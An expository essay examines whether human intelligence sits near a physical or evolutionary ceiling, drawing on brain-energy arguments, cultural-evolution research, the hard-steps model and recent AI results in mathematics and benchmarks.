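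The result depends heavily on the precision of synapses. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits for an average synapse in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. If 5 bits were enough everywhere, the minimum energy for synapses would be 64 times lower. He argues that the most precise synapses account for most of the total, and that artificial networks seem to need about 8 bits to learn well, even though they can often run on fewer. This is a reasonable argument that some synapses need 8 bits, but nobody has shown that most do.

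Cannell also thinks energy explains why brains are so slow. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times per second, while computer chips switch about a billion times. Energy use rises in proportion to speed, so a similar brain that ran a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts. No animal could eat enough to supply that much power, but a machine could draw it from the grid. Slowness may therefore be a sensible way for the brain to use a small energy supply, and it doesn't show that minds in general have to be slow.

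### The 2023 prize contest

In 2023 a reader offered $250 for an in-depth check of Cannell's physics in the post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, which drew more than 100 detailed comments. Yudkowsky objected that a single synaptic signal involves around 10,000 transmitter molecules and thousands of ions, all of which the cell has to pump back, and that each of these steps releases heat the cell can't recover. He didn't see how such a process could be within a factor of 1,000 of the best possible, let alone a factor of ten.

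Cannell replied that the synapse looks wasteful only if it performs a one-bit operation. In his view, a synapse also stores a memory, multiplies the incoming signal by it, and adjusts the memory as the brain learns. He estimated that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more to do the same. Yudkowsky answered that none of this explained why the brain needed so many molecules.

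Another commenter objected that simulating a process may take far more computation than the process itself usefully does. Simulating the gas in a container might take 10¹⁵ calculations per second, but the gas isn't calculating anything. Similarly, imitating a synapse might take 8 bits of precision even if the brain could think just as well with less precise synapses. Cannell answered that people rate computer chips by their capacity, however badly the software uses it, and that he was rating the brain the same way. His reply is fair, but it limits his conclusion to the brain's hardware.

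The physicist Steven Byrnes disputed the calculation for wires. In a metal wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises everywhere at practically the same time, so the wire doesn't hold a row of separate bits to copy and erase. The Landauer limit therefore doesn't apply to each nanometre. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which names Byrnes as one of four winners, also reproduces a worked example by the commenter spxtr. If 1 watt of signal enters 100 metres of a particular coaxial cable, 0.906 watts turn into heat, and the cable can carry up to 160 billion bits per second. At that rate, it uses about 0.06 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's lower bound of about 10.

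The example shows that his bound is not a law of physics for all wires. It matters less for brains, because a cable nearly 3 centimetres thick would not fit in a skull, and an axon has to renew its pulse along the way by letting ions through its membrane. Cannell cites an estimate by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle that a pulse uses only about twice the Landauer limit per nanometre of axon. If so, axons may be efficient for long chains of ion channels, but a system that sent signals another way might use much less energy.

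The contest's organiser had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but was "much more skeptical" by the end and thought the tile model was probably invalid. The calculation for synapses doesn't depend on that model, so this criticism doesn't apply to it.

### What counts as an operation?

Two other papers put the brain even closer to the limit than Cannell does because they count far more operations. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) treats each tiny movement of charge in the voltage sensor of an ion channel as a logical operation. This gives the human cortex more than 1.2 × 10²¹ operations per second, which would take 3.6 watts at the Landauer limit. Levy and Calvert's audit has the same total, so by this count the cortex wastes almost no energy.

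Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, simulated small groups of neurons and counted the repeating patterns of activity that they could produce. Scaled up to a whole brain, their model gives 6.24 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second and an energy use 1.26 times the physical minimum. But a brain doesn't necessarily use every pattern that its neurons could produce, so counting possible patterns may overstate how much it calculates.

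| What counts as an operation | Compared with | The brain uses |
|---|---|---|
| One synaptic signal, counted as one bit | The Landauer limit | 7 to 70 million times as much |
| One bit in the timing of a pulse (Levy and Calvert) | The Landauer limit | About 100 million times as much |
| One 8-bit synaptic operation, with its wiring (Cannell) | The least energy for noisy carriers and tiled wires | About 10 times as much |
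| One calculation in a simulated network (Ma and Guo) | The Landauer limit | 1.26 times as much |
| One movement of an ion channel's sensor (*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons*) | The Landauer limit | About the same |

Most of the gap between Cannell's figure and the simple comparison comes from different definitions of the minimum energy. Moving 65,536 carriers at 0.1 electronvolts each takes about 350,000 times the Landauer limit. If each synaptic signal needs that much, the brain uses 20 to 200 times the minimum, rather than 7 million to 70 million times. Counting the energy needed for wiring reduces the excess further.

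Cannell also holds different things fixed than Levy and Calvert do. Their figure of 10⁸ compares a neuron's energy use with the physical minimum for the same few bits, while their optimum of 2,000 inputs assumes ordinary neurons. Cannell's factor of ten assumes a brain of the present size, made of noisy carriers and tiled wires, that needs 8-bit precision. He accepts that the brain may be a few factors of ten further from the limit if its size can change, because a smaller brain would have shorter wires. The two results are compatible, because neurons could be nearly as efficient as neurons can be and still use millions of times more energy than some other system would need for the same computation.

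### How well do brains use what their senses take in?

Some parts of the nervous system do reach a physical limit on performance. In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne found that people in the dark can see a flash when their retinas absorb only about 5 to 14 photons, the smallest units of light. The photons fell on some 500 rods, the cells that detect dim light, so hardly any rod could have absorbed more than one. Later recordings confirmed that individual rods respond to single photons. A monkey's rod contains about 100 million molecules of light-sensitive pigment but gives a false signal only about once every 160 seconds, so each molecule goes off by accident about once in 500 years.

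Rods can respond to a single photon, and no detector can respond to less, so in that sense they cannot become more sensitive. But they use a lot of energy, even in darkness, when they usually have no light to signal. Haruhisa Okawa and colleagues estimated in 2008 that a mouse rod in darkness uses about 100 million molecules of ATP per second. At the Landauer limit, that would be enough energy to erase nearly 3 billion bits per second.

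Elsewhere in the visual system, saving energy seems to have mattered more than performance. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes earlier experiments on the synapse that passes signals from the retina to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Larger currents at this synapse would transmit more information, but the natural currents transmit the most information per unit of energy. This is unusually direct evidence of a trade-off in a real brain, and it suggests that with unlimited food, an animal could transmit more information through this synapse without any new kind of cell.

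Other work supports the wider theory of efficient coding, which holds that neurons represent information with as little energy as possible. *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* trained artificial networks to save energy, and the networks learned to predict their input and suppress the signals they expected, as many neuroscientists think real brains do. The result held even when the researchers greatly changed the relative energy of pulses and synaptic signals. Koren and colleagues tested more realistic models of efficient coding and found that they matched the behaviour and connections of real neurons. According to a summary in the journal eLife, these models are too simple to cover everything brains do.

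This evidence mostly concerns sensing and passing on signals, which animals have been doing for hundreds of millions of years. Much less information reaches behaviour. Zheng and Meister estimated from tasks such as typing that people act at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist produces 120 words per minute, or about 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character conveys only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits per second. An expert who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studied it for 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits, which works out to about 12 bits per second.

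At 20 watts, the brain uses 2 joules for each bit of chosen behaviour, about 7 × 10²⁰ times the Landauer limit. This comparison is as unfair as the first one, because the brain also uses that energy to keep the body alive, maintain memories and rule out vast numbers of worse actions. But it shows that a synapse's efficiency reveals little about how efficiently a whole person thinks.

The brain uses almost as much energy at rest as it does during hard thinking. Jamadar (2025) reports that working towards a goal raises the brain's energy use only about 5% above its resting level, which would be about 1 watt.

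### Efficient hardware can run a poor algorithm

Cannell says his post doesn't directly address the brain's software, meaning how well its learned algorithms suit important tasks, but he does argue that some of its circuits are efficient. People can recognise a complicated scene in about a tenth of a second to a second, and each stage of processing takes about 10 milliseconds, so the brain needs some 10 to 100 steps. This is good evidence that vision wastes little time, but weaker evidence about planning or mathematics, and Cannell concedes that brains are probably inefficient at multiplying large numbers.

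During the contest he went further and argued that brains are unlikely to leave room for huge gains in software, because natural selection, which optimised their hardware, had just as long to optimise their wiring and methods of learning. This is plausible for seeing and moving, which almost every animal with a brain has had to do, but abstract reasoning has mattered to far fewer species and for a much shorter time. A method of reasoning may also be harder for selection to improve than the size of a current, which can change a little at a time.

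A commenter on the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* post quoted Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has estimated the computing power needed to match a brain. Carlsmith warns that the most efficient ways of performing tasks "need not resemble the brain's ways". A calculation based on what synapses do can therefore show how much computing is enough for human thought, but not the minimum needed.

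In the earlier example of searching a list of a million names, the better method needs about 20 checks instead of 500,000. If every check takes the same energy, the same neurons can do the search with 25,000 times less energy. Measuring how far human thought is from the best possible would require knowing the least work each problem needs, and nobody knows that for most of the problems people care about.

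## Is the human level a ceiling, or the first level at which civilisation could begin?

Human intelligence may be at its present level because that was enough to start a civilisation, not because brains have reached their limits. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted on organism.earth). He adds that humans filled this niche because they got there first, not because they were ideally suited to it.

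The argument depends on culture changing much faster than genes. Suppose that selection slowly makes a species more intelligent until it is just able to start a civilisation. The species will then build cities and laboratories before selection can raise its intelligence much further, so its scientists will be near the minimum level for civilisation, however high the limit for biological brains is. *How intelligent are we*, a blog post on Technically Exists, adds that if a lower level had been enough, civilisation would have begun earlier, and less intelligent people would now be asking the question.

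### Culture and genes, measured in generations

Culture changes faster than bodies. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compared human technologies with the bodies of animals and found that technology changed faster. The paper corrected for the length of time over which each change was measured, because change seems slower over long periods, when many changes reverse and cancel out. The result held after a further correction for how quickly each species breeds.

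The table converts some periods of human history into generations of 25 years. The last column gives the rise in average intelligence if people one standard deviation above average always had 1% more surviving children. This calculation uses a heritability of 0.5 and variation that never runs out.

| Period | Years | Generations | Possible rise (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First steam engines to the Moon landing | 260 | 10 | 0.05 |
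| First writing to today | 5,000 | 200 | 1 |
| First farming to today | 12,000 | 480 | 2.4 |
| Earliest *Homo sapiens* to first farming | 288,000 | 11,500 | 58 |

The first three rows of the table fit Bostrom's argument. Even a new mutation with a 3% advantage needs about 875 generations to spread through a large population, so none that arose after farming began has had time to spread that far. Selection on existing variants was also weaker than assumed in the table. The ancient DNA from Europe and the Near East suggests a rise of only about 2 or 3 IQ points in 10,000 years.

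### The long wait before farming

The last row is a problem for the argument. *Homo sapiens* lived for about 11,500 generations before anyone farmed. If people could have started a civilisation throughout that time, selection had plenty of time to raise their intelligence well past the minimum. If they could not, something must have changed shortly before farming began.

A late genetic breakthrough is possible but unlikely, because people began to farm independently in the Near East, China, New Guinea and the Americas within several thousand years of each other. The ancestors of the farmers in New Guinea and the Near East had by then lived apart for some 50,000 years, so the same breakthrough would have had to occur more than once or spread a very long way.

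Climate is a better explanation, because the last ice age ended just before the first farms appeared. *Evolutionary Thinking in Microeconomic Models* describes a proposal that people have had the capacity for complex culture for about 250,000 years, and that the steadier climate after the ice age may have made accumulated knowledge more useful. In the model in *Game-Changing Innovations*, culture can also jump suddenly without any biological change, because an invention can change the conditions for later inventions, for example by allowing a larger population.

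Culture also sometimes changed slowly enough for natural selection to keep up. Some kinds of stone tool stayed much the same for hundreds of thousands of years. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates that human ancestors began to make flaked stone tools about 3.9 million years ago, before their brains tripled in size. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates the first signs of cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on the last, to between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. The evidence is stone tools so difficult to make that few people could work out the method alone.

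The minimum level for civilisation therefore depends on circumstances. With a steadier climate, people might have started farming 200,000 years ago, and a somewhat less intelligent species might manage it today, so "stupidest possible" is probably too strong a description of humans.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. During the long period before farming, selection may have kept intelligence near the best level for hunter-gatherers, or pushed it up at some times and down at others. Either could have happened without brains coming close to a physical limit. It would be a coincidence if the level that suited hunter-gatherers, and was enough for farming once the climate allowed it, were also the highest that neurons could reach.

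### How much comes from shared knowledge?

Bostrom treats individual intelligence as what a species needs before it can start a civilisation. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others think that human success depends more on knowledge accumulated by many people over many generations. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that humans may be cleverer than other animals, but argue that nobody is nearly clever enough to work out alone everything needed to survive in even one habitat.

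The explorer Sir John Franklin sailed for the Arctic in 1845 with a large, well-equipped crew, and ice trapped them for two winters. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Robert Boyd points out in *Culture* that the Central Inuit had raised children in the same region for centuries. The British sailors had brains as good as those of the Inuit, but they had not learned how to find food there.

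A clever individual can do worse by ignoring tradition. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* cites Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People make it safe by soaking and toasting it for a long time. Small amounts of cyanide have no taste but do serious harm over the years, so someone who skipped part of the process to save work would notice nothing wrong at first.

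Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, go further and argue that new ideas come mainly from large networks of people who copy, combine and slightly alter what others know, rather than from a talented few. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, add that legal, political and scientific institutions can make a group wiser by changing which ways of thinking its members use.

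In a simple model of this process, each generation invents a fixed number of useful techniques, d, and forgets a share, l, of those it inherited. The stock of techniques settles at d/l, where each generation forgets as many as it invents.

| Share forgotten per generation | Stock with 1 invention per generation | Stock with 2 inventions | Generations to get halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1 |
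| 10% | 10 | 20 | 7 |
| 1% | 100 | 200 | 69 |

Cutting the share of knowledge forgotten from 50% to 1% multiplies the stock of knowledge by 50, while doubling inventiveness only doubles it. A modest genetic change that made people better at copying one another could have had an enormous effect, even without making anyone better at solving new problems. This would explain how brains so similar to those of chimpanzees could produce such different results.

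But inventiveness also matters in the model, because doubling it doubles the stock at every level of forgetting. Bostrom (2009), in a short essay also called *Superintelligence*, argues that brain power is the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. This is compatible with Henrich's view, because culture could account for most of the human lead over chimpanzees while individual intelligence limited how quickly that lead grew.

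The forum post *Limits to Learning* takes the cultural account to its extreme by putting the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans at "small to none". This is hard to believe, because chimpanzees raised in human homes, surrounded by human culture, learned hardly any speech. Learning from others also takes ability. In a 2026 model, *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, simulated individuals who could represent too little about the world gave one another cues too unreliable to be worth copying. Those who could represent a great deal did not need to copy, so social learning took hold only at intermediate capacities. The paper also cites evidence that culture starts to accumulate only after individuals reach certain levels of problem-solving.

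Culture may have made brains larger. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models species in which a larger brain can hold more knowledge, including knowledge learned from others. In the model, a larger brain is more useful when there is more to learn. If this happened in human ancestors, the best brain size depended on how much the people around them knew, and we can infer little about what neurons could do from the level that evolution reached.

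The cultural account weakens the popular argument that human brains must be near a maximum because humans have achieved things as impressive as a Moon landing. That achievement took knowledge stored over thousands of years and the work of hundreds of thousands of people, so it is poor evidence of how well any one brain can think.

### Gains that a species can make only once

Yudkowsky presents an imaginary debate about whether anything like the leap from apes to humans could happen again. One side argues that the leap came from sharing knowledge, which people can do and apes mostly can't. On this view, that threshold can be crossed only once, so cleverer brains would bring much smaller gains.

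The other side replies that people may be only just over the threshold, or, in Yudkowsky's phrase, 1% over it and not 99%. People share knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, and every child has to start from nothing. Minds that could copy complete skills directly from one to another, or make thousands of copies of an Einstein, would share knowledge far better.

Being 1% over the threshold might still bring most of the benefit. Passing on 1% of their knowledge might let a thousand individuals outperform a hundred million who pass on none, but passing on all of it might not let them outperform a hundred million who pass on 1%. Yudkowsky replies that printing and the industrial revolution that followed seem to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, which would be odd if speech had already brought most of the gains from sharing. The example is suggestive, though many other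 things changed in those centuries. The forgetting model gives no reason to expect the gains to stop either, since cutting the share forgotten from 1% to 0.1% would multiply the stock of knowledge by another ten.

A different threshold might be generality, the ability to think about anything. People can grasp ideas, such as the number thirty-seven, that Yudkowsky thinks chimpanzees can't represent. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a "General Intelligence Theorem" holds that any mind at the human level can think about everything thinkable, so no mind can be more general. Human brains have at least some generality. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that brains that evolved among people who chipped handaxes later invented nuclear reactors, without first growing a special region for it.

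Egan's theorem resembles a real result about computers, that a simple machine can imitate any other computer if it has enough time and memory. Yudkowsky objects that this ability implies very little about understanding. If imitation were enough, even an immortal mouse would count as fully general. Someone who can't learn linear algebra could, with endless time and paper, work through every step of a simulation of the mathematician John von Neumann. That person would still not understand linear algebra, even though the simulated von Neumann would.

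The threshold could still matter if the world contained nothing useful beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky concedes that people seem able to grasp every future technology they can now imagine. But people are unlikely to imagine a technology that depends on ideas they can't grasp, so this is weak evidence.

He is willing to believe that human ancestors crossed real thresholds. He doubts that such a young species is already 99% past one, rather than 10% or 0.03%, and he finds it even less likely that no large thresholds remain. The percentages are guesses, and he admits that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute a one-time gain. But anyone who thinks the gains have ended needs to explain why they ended at the human level, and there is no good explanation in the debate.

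### Does selection for intelligence end once language exists?

James Miles offers such a reason in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (Philosophy Now, 2024). He thinks intelligence has two ceilings. The first keeps most animals at a fairly low level, because cleverer primates are better at cheating and so can cooperate only in small groups. Language and shared ideas let humans get past it and cooperate in groups of thousands or millions. The second ceiling exists because culture now holds these groups together, which Miles argues leaves natural selection with nothing to act on. Intelligence would then stay where it was when language arose, at an IQ of around 100, here and on every other planet.

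Miles and Bostrom both think intelligence stopped rising soon after culture took over. Bostrom thinks this is because selection has not had time to raise it further, while Miles thinks selection on it has ended.

Selection continues because inherited differences can still affect how many children survive. It was acting on genetic scores for education in twentieth-century Iceland, and ancient DNA shows related scores changing thousands of years after language must have existed. Culture can also create new selection. After people began to keep dairy animals, gene variants that let adults digest milk became common in several populations.

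But if Miles were right that intelligence no longer affected reproduction, harmful mutations would build up and average intelligence would fall. An IQ of 100 is only the human average, so the figure has no meaning on another planet. Even if selection had stopped, that would explain only why intelligence had stopped rising, and neurons might still be capable of much more.

### What observers can't learn from their own existence

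A selection effect weakens the evidence about how intelligence evolved, because only planets that produced intelligence have anyone to examine that evidence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, compare a case where intelligence like ours evolves on most planets that have life with a case where it evolves on one such planet in 10^1000. In both cases, everyone who asks how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, so the mere fact that humans exist doesn't show which case is true.

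This effect could hide enormous luck in any step that led to humans, including the origin of life, complex cells and the first neurons. It can't hide luck in the same way in traits that evolved outside the human line, because humans would exist without them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from humans.

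Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals was probably not extremely hard. They add that these animals may think in ways that could never develop into human intelligence. They also say the evidence doesn't show how hard neurons were to evolve, because all these animals inherited them from the same ancestor.

Some philosophers deny that one's own existence is neutral evidence. Suppose that a coin toss creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. One school holds that each person, before learning anything else, should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails would create 100 times as many people in that position. The other school holds that the two remain equally likely. The first view strongly favours the idea that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be far more observers. Shulman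 and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a firm conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence.

### Why little luck can hide in the last few million years

Timing gives a better test. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that evolution had to pass through one or two "hard steps" to produce humans, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where every hard step happens in time, the timing of the steps follows a recognisable pattern.

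Robin Hanson explains the pattern by imagining a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The hardest three would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours. We hear only about burglars who succeed, and for them the three hardest locks all take about the same time, roughly 15 to 20 minutes each, because any burglar who spent longer on one would have run out of time. On average, the time left at the end is also about as long as the time spent on one hard lock.

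Earth will probably stay habitable for about another 1.1 billion years, a fifth of its total habitable period of 5.5 billion years. Under Carter's model, each hard step on a successful planet is equally likely to fall anywhere in the habitable period. The chance that all n steps fall in the first four fifths is therefore 0.8^n.

| Number of hard steps | Chance of finishing this early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
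| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion |

Earth's history is consistent with a handful of hard steps but not with dozens. The steps should lie hundreds of millions of years apart. If there were seven hard steps and the last produced human intelligence, the chance that any of the other six happened in the last 6 million years would be below 1%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has occurred since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

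That makes the fossil record of human brains more reliable evidence. Brains tripled in size through many small changes, in at least three lines of *Homo*, so one lucky step can't explain the growth. But one of those changes, perhaps in language, could still have been rare. Carter suggested that the final advance in brain development was a hard step.

The observer effect also hides only the luck that observers needed to exist. Nobody has to be much cleverer than a human to ask how intelligence evolved, so the effect is not evidence that a ceiling lies either just above us or far away.

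### Were there any hard steps?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may have been no hard steps. The usual candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. These five events happened about 0.84 billion years apart on average, close to the 0.9 billion years that Carter's model predicts for five hard steps in 5.5 billion years. But researchers chose the five events after the fact, which makes the match less impressive.

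People think of these steps as improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues point out that other cases may have died out without trace. Plants and algae descend from a cell that captured a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. This looked like a unique event until biologists recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing only 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants, so if it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about it.

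The first group of organisms to fill a way of life may also outcompete any newcomers before they become good at it. Humans could be an example. Other members of the genus *Homo* may have been close to human intelligence, or have reached it, before our species replaced them.

Carter inferred that there were hard steps because humans appeared late in Earth's habitable period and he could not otherwise explain the delay. Mills and colleagues propose that too little oxygen caused it. Judging by the highest settlements today, people need at least 53 to 59% of the present amount of oxygen in the air. Oxygen has stayed above that level for only about the last 400 million years, so humans could not have lived during the first 91% of Earth's history. Open fires need about 88% of the present amount.

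This explanation for the delay is plausible, but only if the rise of oxygen was likely. Mills and colleagues accept that if it was not, there would still be hard steps, but geological ones, and they do not claim to have disproved Carter's model. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends that model, arguing that hard steps are the simplest explanation for why we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) still treats the genetic code and symbolic language as major bottlenecks.

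The dispute affects how special the human level is. Miles relies on a 1995 list by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry that counts human language among eight major transitions in the history of life. As Mills and colleagues explain, many biologists now reserve "major transition" for cases where separate organisms join into a larger one that reproduces as a unit, as cells did in the first animals. Human societies don't meet that definition. If several related species were approaching human intelligence at once, ordinary selection could produce it fairly easily, as one would expect if the human level were the first at which civilisation could begin rather than a ceiling.

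### Would a ceiling on brains apply to other minds?

Most of the limits on brains come from bodies and neurons. A machine doesn't have to fit through a birth canal or survive childhood, and it can send signals far faster than an axon can. Even Jacob Cannell, who thinks the brain's hardware is close to the practical limit for its size, expects machines to gain speed by using much more power.

Machines have already passed people in parts of mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and its model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Alpöge reports guiding the approach until Claude moved far ahead near the end (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*,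 November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof introduced a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

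Yudkowsky's 2013 list of abilities that humans lack includes carrying out very long chains of thought without error. Someone reading the proof's 17 million lines at five seconds a line, for eight hours every day, would need about eight years. According to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), a later version has only 76,000 lines. Reading that version at the same pace would take about two weeks. So people may be able to follow such a proof even though generations of mathematicians failed to find one.

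Leading models still do worse than people at other work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer a question correctly every time, including in slightly altered versions. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers.

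The mathematical results are direct evidence that, at least in proving theorems, the limit for any physical mind is above anything that people had achieved alone. They are not evidence that neurons could do better, or that selection could have reached a better brain. The machines run on chips, without the brain's limit of about 20 watts, and they learned from a vast amount of human writing, so they also benefit from the accumulated culture that Henrich describes.

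The models' uneven results partly match the history of selection. Animals have needed to see for more than 500 million years, and most of the models' mistakes on the easy questions are in vision. Our ancestors didn't have to prove theorems, and machines have moved ahead of people at that. But evolution can't explain the whole pattern, because judging which research finding matters most is as new to humans as proving theorems, and people are still better at it than machines.
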